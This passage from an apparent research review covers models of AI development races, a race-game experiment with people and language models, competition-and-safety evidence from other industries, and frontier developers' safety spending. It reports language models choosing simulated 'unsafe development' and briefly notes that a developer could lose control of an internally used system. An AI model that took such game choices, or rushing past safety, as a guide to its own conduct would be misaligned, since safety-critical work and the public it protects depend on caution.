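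A laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, this lowers the chance of disaster per attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. Catching up therefore makes the race safer if the laggard would otherwise have used the riskier version. If it would have waited, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because both states then start using technology that is not yet fully safe.

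The leader has less reason to gamble, since it will probably reach the safe version first. But a laggard's disaster would harm the leader too, so the leader may use its own technology early to end the race before that happens. If the leader expects both states to be careful once they are level, it has less to fear from the laggard catching up and can wait.

Other governments could therefore make the race safer by helping a frustrated laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against using this as a general rule and suggest reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

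### How a safety improvement can backfire

The trade-off between safety and performance also affects how long the states are willing to wait. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and a weaker, better-understood version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The overall risks below follow from the model's rules:

| Chance of disaster from using the strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
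|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if they become level | 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits; both use the strongest if they become level | 10% |
| 16% | Both use the strongest version they have | 17% |
| 10% | Both use the strongest version they have | 11% |

Reducing the strongest version's risk from 22 to 16 percent quadruples the overall risk because the states stop waiting and use it. Economists call this response risk compensation, and Gan's developers show it too when they respond to better safety with faster research. Once the states are using the strongest version, further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk. Bitter rivals start using it sooner, so safety research is more likely to help them.

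Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to wait before sharing a small safety improvement for a powerful weapon, but they don't argue against sharing safety research in general. They assume in their calculations that the states settle on the safest stable outcome available, so a real race could be more dangerous than their figures indicate.

### When rivals can see each other's progress

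Stafford and colleagues' states always know who is ahead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the 2023 paper on information in technology races, examined what happens when they don't. In the basic race model, the smallest lead guarantees victory, and public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues added luck, using a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. With two developers,

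chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

A lead of 0.1 gives a developer a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20.

Public information has two opposite effects. Developers that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives a developer little advantage, and developers that know they are far apart quickly become more careful. A developer that can't see its rival can't rule out a close race, so it keeps taking risks. In one example with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if *m* is above about 6.

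Emery and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a losing developer's system can do harm too. This makes developers less careful. Suppose enmity is 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and the risk depends equally on both developers' precautions. Each developer then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, because each precaution still slows it down as much but gives it only half the protection if it wins.

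### From states to firms

Emery and colleagues model both states and firms, whereas Stafford and colleagues wrote about states. Stafford and colleagues' reasoning can still apply to firms, because it requires only a reward for being first, a penalty for losing and a trade-off between safety and performance. It also holds when a disaster harms only whoever causes it, although a leader then has no reason to rush to prevent a rival's accident.

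Companies and states probably differ in how much they lose by coming second. A company that loses a race can often go on selling its product, so a large technology company that falls behind has less reason to gamble than a state facing a hostile power. A start-up that would go bankrupt is more like the frustrated laggard. Companies, unlike rival states, also have governments above them that can impose a common rule.

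Both models also end with one winner, whereas AI companies release products repeatedly and share a market. Choi and colleagues analyze a situation closer to this.

### Why two firms release too early

In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms face the choice described earlier, between releasing a system at once and testing it for a period first. A firm alone in the market earns 1 in each of the two periods if its product is safe and loses *L* if it is unsafe. If both firms are in the market, they split the profits and losses. A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its product is safe and withdraws it if not. If a firm enters after its rival has released a safe product, the rival keeps a share *k* of the market, where *k* is more than half.

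Suppose each period's profit and the cost of an unsafe product are both $1 billion, and each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. The two products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and the tests are perfect. The paper's formulas then give these expected profits per firm, in millions of dollars:

| Share kept by an early firm | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early alone | Waits alone | Stable outcome |
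|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225 | 175 | 260 | 90 | Both release early |
| 70% | 225 | 175 | 215 | 135 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 60% | 225 | 175 | 170 | 180 | Both wait |

Both firms would earn more if both waited than if both released early. But if an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market, each gains by releasing early whatever the other does. A firm that releases early earns $260 million instead of $225 million if its rival waits, and $175 million instead of $90 million if its rival releases early too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The race also raises the chance of harm from zero to 55 percent, because perfect tests would have caught every unsafe product.

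A firm deciding whether to release early weighs a first-period loss against a second-period gain. In the first period, an early release earns (1 − *λ*) − *λL* on average, where *λ* is the chance that the product is unsafe. Here that is a loss of $100 million. In the second period, the early firm gains extra market share if both products are safe. This gain is worth the chance that both are safe times (*k* − ½), or $135 million when *k* is 80 percent. Because the gain exceeds the loss, a firm releases early even if its rival waits.

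The 55 percent risk, which seems too high for any company to accept, reflects the assumption that an unsafe product costs its owner only one period's profit. If an unsafe product cost its owner nine times as much, an 11 percent risk would produce the same first-period loss. The gain from being early would then be larger, because both products would be safe more often.

### Fear of missing out

When an early firm keeps 70 percent of the market, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If each expects the other to wait, neither gains by releasing first. If each expects the other to release, releasing is better than waiting, because the two firms share the first-period loss and the one that waits loses customers. Choi and colleagues attribute the early release in this case to fear of missing out.

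At 70 percent, policymakers need only give each firm a believable assurance that its rival will wait, because each firm then prefers to wait too, but at 80 percent, each would break a promise to wait.

Similar technologies make early release more likely. If the two firms' risks were independent, the chance that both products are safe would fall from 45 to 20 percent. A firm that released early would then face a rival less often, so its head start would be worth less. Even if that head start brought an 80 percent share, it would be stable for both firms to wait.

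### Waiting to learn from a rival

When products are similar, a firm can also learn from its rival's release. Suppose each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and the correlation between the two is 0.5. The chance that the firm's own product is unsafe falls to 10 percent if the rival's product turns out to be safe and rises to 60 percent if the rival's product does harm.

This lesson is less useful to a firm with better tests of its own. After the rival's product has done harm, a clean result from a test that catches 90 percent of unsafe products lowers the risk from 60 to 13 percent, while a test that catches only half lowers it to 43 percent. A firm with very good tests may therefore release after a clean result whatever happened to its rival. Waiting would then not change its decision, so the rival's early release only gives it a reason to hurry. A firm with weaker tests has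 more reason to let the rival go first.

This can lead both firms to wait even when an early release would raise their combined profit. Suppose the products are again either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. Tests catch 80 percent of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market. The expected profits, again in millions of dollars, are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
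|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 92 | 160 |
| Firm releases early | 40 | 100 |

Together the firms would earn $200 million if at least one released early, but only $184 million if both waited. Each would rather have the other take the risk, so both wait. If the risks were unrelated, a firm could still have a reason to wait, because its rival's product might fail and leave the firm with the whole market.

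Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only in terms of the firms' profits. In the example, the chance of harm is 60 percent after an early release and about 22 percent if both firms wait and test. The paper also shows that if the possible harm to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society is best off when neither firm releases early.

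### How the problem changes as risk rises

The paper's general case allows for imperfect tests and partial correlation. With an unsafe product still costing one period's profit and an early firm keeping 80 percent of the market, the results are:

| Chance that a product is unsafe | How competition can distort release, compared with joint profit |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | No distortion: both release early, which also maximises joint profit |
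| 50–62% | Firms may release too early |
| 62–73% | Firms may release too late |
| Above 73% | No distortion: both wait |

The last three rows show Choi and colleagues' three regimes. The quality of the tests and the correlation between the risks determine whether a distortion occurs within the middle two. If an early firm keeps only 60 percent of the market, the change from too early to too late comes at 55 percent instead of 62 percent.

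These regimes assume that when two outcomes are stable, the firms choose the one that is better for both. If fear of missing out can prevent this, the firms may release too early over a wider range, including part of the range where the table shows them releasing too late. More accurate tests don't consistently solve the problem, because they make waiting more attractive but leave less to learn from a rival.

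All these results concern when firms release, not how much they spend on safety. In the model, tests are free and their accuracy is fixed, so competition cannot change how much a firm spends on them. A longer wait counts as safety investment in the form of delay, but the model cannot show whether a firm that delays also has a larger safety budget. The paper leaves that question to future research.

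The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. This assumption fits a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers better than an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release. It doesn't fit a catastrophe that leaves no second period. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight AI because it weakens the first-mover advantage, but open-weight models would also remove the option to withdraw, which limits the losses from an early release in their analysis.

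### When two firms can keep a slower pace

Two firms can also avoid a race if each slows down on condition that the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused.

The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when such restraint can last. An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A firm's profits grow by 20 percent a year when it develops at full speed and shrink by 10 percent a year when its rival does. Safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm's capability. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both stay level with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5 percent and there is no danger of disaster. The outcome depends on the yearly danger once they go beyond safety knowledge:

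- Below 5 percent, the extra growth from racing is worth more to both firms than safety, so a slower pace cannot last.
- From 5 to 10 percent, both prefer the slower pace, but either pace can be stable. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 10 percent, constant racing is no longer stable. A firm that is ahead gives up 10 percentage points of growth by slowing to the pace of safety, but avoids a greater danger until its rival catches up.

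In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms at the slower pace, because if either speeds up, the other races from then on. The threat works less well when firms can hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this with a fixed delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build up a lead before its rival responds.

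The greater the danger, the longer systems can stay hidden without making the slower pace unsustainable. When firms in the example discount future profits by 15 percent a year and the yearly danger is 5.5 percent, the slower pace can last only if systems stay hidden for about a year or less. The limit rises to about two years when the danger is 6 percent and about eight years when it is 8 percent. Above 10 percent, the slower pace can last however long systems stay hidden. Firms may still race whenever systems stay hidden for any length of time, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

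These limits may be too generous. In the model, a hidden system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, but a real developer could lose control of a system it uses only internally.

Emery and colleagues are less favorable to openness partly because the developers in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information to decide how hard to race but not to punish a rival that breaks an understanding.

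### Detecting that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* examines a more drastic choice, in which a firm that stops development can never restart. The danger ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a point that can be calculated. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become a stable outcome, because the first firm to stop falls behind its rival while the danger continues.

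Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Faster detection then gets a quicker response for a firm that stops first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

The paper's example, in which a disaster is very likely in each period, shows both effects. If news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average, and each firm sees a 10 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, then stopping together and racing forever are both stable outcomes. If the average delay falls to 1.25 periods, both firms race forever, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped becomes too tempting. If each firm sees a 15 percent chance, the shorter delay helps. Racing forever is a stable outcome with the longer delay, but with the shorter one, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 67 percent. Fudenberg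 and Koh conclude that faster detection alone need not solve the problem.

### How the models compare

The models measure different things, so "safer" means something different in each row below. Only some rows concern the resources a developer devotes to safety.

| Change in competition | Model | What changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead narrows and everyone can see it | Armstrong and colleagues | The leader's safety level | Down |
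| More firms share the same resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The share of resources spent on safety | Down |
| More developers join, each with its own computing power | Gan, main version | Time taken before advanced AI arrives | Down |
| More than two developers face the same unknown threshold | Polborn | Restrictions on the technology | Up |
| Customers reward visible safety more | The illustrative formula for customers and delay | Spending on visible safety | Up, unless delay costs rise more |
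| A capable laggard catches up with a bitter rival | Stafford and colleagues | Caution in using the technology | Up |
| A laggard that would have waited catches up | Stafford and colleagues | Caution in using the technology | Down |
| Capabilities become public and small leads decide the race | Emery and colleagues | Average safety of the outcome | Down |
| Capabilities become public and luck matters more | Emery and colleagues | Average safety of the outcome | Often up |
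| The first-mover advantage grows | Choi and colleagues | Willingness to test before release | Down |
| A rival releases first, risks are similar and tests are weak | Choi and colleagues | Willingness to wait | Often up |
| Rivals can hide new systems for longer | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Ability to keep a slower pace | Down at moderate danger |
| Firms detect sooner that a rival has stopped | Fudenberg and Koh | Willingness to stop | Up or down, depending on trust |

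## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

The evidence on which of these models is right is indirect, because nobody can rerun the AI industry with a different number of developers. Researchers have had people and language models play simplified races, and economists have studied other industries where the amount of competition changed or differed from place to place.

### A race between two players

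Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid online participants to act as companies in a technology race. Each player faced one rival, and in every round both chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half.

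Unsafe development also earned more points within each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing all the points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had developed unsafely in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

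Even at the highest maximum, players had a strong incentive to take some risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and the rival always develops safely. A player who also always develops safely will tie and earn 59 points. A player who develops unsafely once wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, after allowing for a 10 percent risk of a setback. Developing unsafely in all nine rounds would bring only about 12 points. A single unsafe round helps so much because, as in the basic race model, the smallest lead wins the whole prize.

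### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to develop safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured with a choice between lotteries, to predict unsafe development.

The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Players' lottery choices did not predict their behavior in the race.

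Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. In direct comparisons, the difference from each of the other groups is just statistically significant. But South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent group, compared with 43 percent in the 90 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the differences between the groups are no longer significant.

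### How players responded to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han arrived at the finding in their paper's title through exploratory analysis, after their predictions had failed. Their main regression, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, links unsafe development to a rival's previous move and, less firmly, to falling behind.

Players were more likely to develop unsafely if their rival had just done so. Among players who had developed safely in the previous round and were about level with their rival, the odds of developing unsafely were roughly 80 percent higher if the rival had just developed unsafely.

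The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered allows each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe development. Its estimate is less than half as large as this one and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had developed safely, each step that a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just developed unsafely, the estimate is in the opposite direction, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is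 stronger than these results support, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as causal.

The experiment also cannot show whether more competition makes people less careful, because the amount of competition never changed. Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize, and no group developed the technology alone. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in models of shared catastrophe one developer's disaster ruins everyone. The experiment does show that many people in a race will accept a substantial risk to themselves, at least when they have no more than a few pounds at stake.

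### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of unsafe development ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, compared with 56 percent for people.

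The models also responded differently to the maximum risk:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk. It chose unsafe development in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent.

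Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which makes theirs the only one of the two studies to vary the number of rivals. In each race, all the players were copies of the same model:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players grew. But these figures do not isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the payoffs also changed. If everyone developed safely, each player earned a third of a point per round with three players and nothing with four, and lost a fifth of a point with five. The instructions grew longer too, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of players. Pham and colleagues therefore do not treat the differences as an effect of group size.

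Being behind had no consistent effect either. Without instructions about personality, GPT-5-nano developed unsafely 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, to 50 percent for players in last place and 63 percent for leaders. Part of the reversal probably occurred because players that often develop unsafely tend to end up in front.

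The models' instructions affected their choices far more than their position in the race did. Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe development by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance made almost no difference.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Stronger models may do better, but a language model's choice in this game is poor evidence of how a company's managers would weigh the same risk, particularly when a sentence in the prompt can reverse that choice.

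### When customers want less safety

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions at a price fixed by the state. They cannot compete by charging less, but they can lose customers by failing cars, since many owners want a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this is about one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

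Several comparisons suggest that garages with many neighbors were cheating rather than testing cleaner cars. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had neighbors. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate. Garages in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Leniency also helped garages keep customers, since owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

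Fixed prices may have made this worse by leaving garages few other ways to attract customers, but the problem can occur without them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes later work by Chopra and co-authors that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions among carmakers, which set their own prices.

### When an accident stops the income

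Evidence from nuclear power is more encouraging. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell electricity on competitive wholesale markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that stayed under price regulation. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to increase accidents.

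Hausman suggests that competition gave reactor owners a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit when it is offline. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, a shutdown costs $480,000 a day. Under price regulation, utilities could pass their costs on to customers, so they may have had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

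Later work weakens the finding. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* the same year. There is therefore little evidence that deregulation made American reactors less safe, but it is doubtful that it made them safer.

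Deregulation also left fewer nuclear owners, although they faced market prices for the first time. Most nuclear companies had previously owned only one or two reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, describe how ownership then became much more concentrated. Any improvement could have come from running many reactors under one experienced company.

The results may not carry over to other countries. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors worldwide and found that the effects of similar reforms varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. The study measured how reliably reactors ran, which is related to safety but not the same thing.

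Two of Hausman's cautions matter for AI. First, the data cover small events, and nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Second, owners have limited liability for a catastrophic accident, so their own incentives are too weak to prevent one. The proposed explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because that threat makes carelessness expensive. Hausman adds that the result might not hold for a plant close to closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

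### When prices are fixed and when they are not

In the 1990s, English hospitals competed under rules that let them negotiate prices with the health authorities and doctors who bought care for patients. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that heart-attack deaths rose in areas with more competition, while waiting times fell. Buyers could see waiting times, but death rates were not public for most of that period. The paper concluded that hospitals had cut aspects of quality that buyers could not see in order to shorten waiting times.

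From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital, and the government set the price of each treatment, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering better care or a more convenient service. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared areas with more and less competition before and after the reform. Heart-attack deaths fell faster where hospitals had more competition. The paper used these deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality because few people choose a hospital during a heart attack.

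Other evidence suggests that patients rewarded better hospitals. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* reports that heart bypass patients responded more to differences in quality once they could choose their hospital, and that death rates fell.

The size and cause of the improvement remain uncertain, however. Hospitals with more rivals started the decade with higher death rates from heart attacks and hip fractures, and the gap began to close before 2006, so some of the faster improvement may have happened without the reform. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of about 288,000 heart-attack patients, 214,000 stroke patients and 91,000 hip-fracture patients, and found that the effects were not uniform.

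### When firms have less to lose

Competition can also encourage risk by making a firm's future less valuable. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, applied this idea to American banks. Limits on competition had made a banking license valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. Suppose a gamble would earn a bank $5 million but carries a 10 percent chance of failure. If the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, it would lose an average of $10 million of them by gambling, so it should refuse. If competition has cut those profits to $20 million, the average loss is only $2 million and the gamble becomes attractive. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, who evidently thought them safer.

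Deposit insurance made the problem worse because the government guaranteed most deposits, so ordinary depositors had little reason to leave a risky bank. Later economists questioned whether competition always makes banks riskier. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that competition also lowers the interest borrowers pay. Borrowers then have less reason to gamble and are less likely to default, which makes banks safer.

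Airlines provide similar but less direct evidence. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. If competition lowers profits, it might therefore reduce safety. But Rose measured the effect of profits, not the number of rivals, and a badly run airline could be both unprofitable and unsafe. American accident rates also continued to fall after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. The government kept its safety rules, so airlines could compete on price but could not drop required maintenance.

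### Which conditions matter

The results differ partly because the settings varied in whether buyers could tell how safe a product was, whether firms could compete on price, and who suffered if something went wrong.

| Industry | What buyers could see | Prices | Who bore the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions testing | Whether the car passed | Fixed | People breathing the air | More improper passes |
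| Nuclear power after deregulation | Almost nothing, but a regulator inspected plants | Set by the market | Owners after small failures, the public after a disaster | No clear decline in safety |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times but not death rates | Negotiated | Patients | More heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals from 2006 | Some information on quality | Fixed | Patients | Fewer deaths, though the cause is disputed |
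| American banks | Little that insured depositors cared about | Increasingly free | Shareholders and the deposit insurer | More risk, though later theory is divided |
| American airlines | Very little | Free after 1978 | Passengers, crews and airlines | Less profitable airlines had more accidents |

When prices are fixed, firms compete by putting more effort into whatever their customers want, which protects the public only when customers want safety. Hospitals and garages both competed for customers at fixed prices, but patients wanted to survive, while many car owners wanted to avoid a repair bill.

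Frontier AI developers set their own prices, and their customers see reliability much better than other kinds of safety. Research on keeping control of advanced systems is hard for customers to see, as hospital death rates were in the 1990s, so a developer can cut it unnoticed to offer lower prices or an earlier release.

Safeguards against misuse are more like emissions testing, because they mostly protect outsiders and sometimes inconvenience customers. If AI developers behave like the testing garages, newcomers without loyal customers would loosen their safeguards first. But most AI customers do not want help with a crime, whereas the owner of a polluting car benefits directly from an improper pass. A developer that can block dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones should therefore face much less pressure to loosen its safeguards.

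Among these industries, nuclear power is most similar to AI in who would bear the harm from a catastrophe, but its reassuring result depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks. A reactor fault can stop production, and the American regulator can keep the plant closed until the owner fixes the cause. An AI developer also loses revenue when its service fails, so competition gives it good reason to prevent outages. But a model that helps someone design a weapon can keep earning money, and no American agency has comparable power to inspect frontier models and shut them down.

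The studies of banks and airlines fit the earlier point that a start-up struggling to survive may neglect the risk of catastrophe. A developer that expects large profits for many years has more to lose from a disaster that would force it to close. Profits matter more here than the number of rivals, so a developer with many competitors could still be cautious if its business were secure.

The garages, hospitals, banks and airlines in the table sold established services, and the reactors were already running. None of these industries was racing to build a new technology with a prize for finishing first, so the studies test competition for customers. Frontier developers face this competition as well as the competition for a prize tested in the race games, whose players have no customers.

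English hospitals after 2006 are the clearest case in the table of competition improving safety, since the nuclear result is disputed and coincided with a fall in the number of owners. But they are also the weakest analogy to frontier AI. The hospitals competed at fixed prices, most were public bodies without shareholders, and the harm from poor care fell on their own patients. None of this holds for frontier AI when the danger is a catastrophe. The evidence from other industries that competition would protect the public from advanced AI is therefore thin, although the hospital result gives some support to the narrower claim that competition can make AI products more reliable.

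## What frontier developers have spent on safety since 2022

The simplest test of the rival theories would be to compare each developer's safety budget before and after its competition grew stronger, but no leading developer appears to publish one. The evidence is limited to partial measures, such as one week of computing power at Anthropic, a disputed promise at OpenAI and counts of published papers.

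### Money

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty lets Anthropic spend money on safety that stockholders might prefer to keep, but it doesn't set an amount.

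Anthropic's prospectus has not revealed a safety budget. American accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. The ten main points that Mowshowitz (2026) drew from a close reading of the document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cover the company's cash, profits and computing contracts, but include no amount for safety. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company.

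Figures for total spending are easier to find. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Forlini (2026) reports that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power, while Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Developers are more open about the money they give to outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, lists several grants. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an international fund for alignment research in February 2026. A Google DeepMind fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic offers outside safety researchers free use of its models, usually worth $1,000 each.

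These are small sums for such companies. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's revenue would reach a rate of about $43 billion a year around August 2026, at which it would take in $7.5 million in about an hour and a half. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has promised at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. But that money is for health research as well as for protecting society from AI, and OpenAI's answers for the index did not say how much would go to each.

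### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. It planned to spread the work over four years under a new "Superalignment" team, headed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never provided the promised share. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20 percent. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

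In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the 20 percent as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to that one team. If so, computing power for other safety work would count too, and the team's small share wouldn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for the wider category either.

The terms were also unclear. One person told Fortune, and Quartz also reports, that OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. Under either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share shrank, because the promise covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled every year, by the fourth year 20 percent of the original amount would be about 0.7 percent of the total, and 5 percent would be about 0.2 percent.

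The episode fits the prediction that a developer under commercial pressure will first neglect research that customers cannot see. When Leike left, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the accounts come mostly from people who left or who spoke anonymously, and a shortage of chips would have forced OpenAI to turn down some requests even without rivals.

### Six percent at Anthropic

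In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed letting the public see how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research that AI systems did themselves took about 12 percent.

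This 6 percent is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes, but Gan's figure is a share of all computing power, including what a developer uses to serve customers. Anthropic's safety research would be a smaller share of that total. However, the 6 percent probably leaves out the cost of running safeguards on customers' requests, such as classifiers that block dangerous content.

If Anthropic also spent 6 percent of its whole research and development budget on safety, that would have been about $580 million in the first half of 2026. This estimate is rough, since much of the budget pays for staff and one week in July may not be typical. Still, a low percentage can now represent a lot of money. For comparison, Anthropic's entire revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million.

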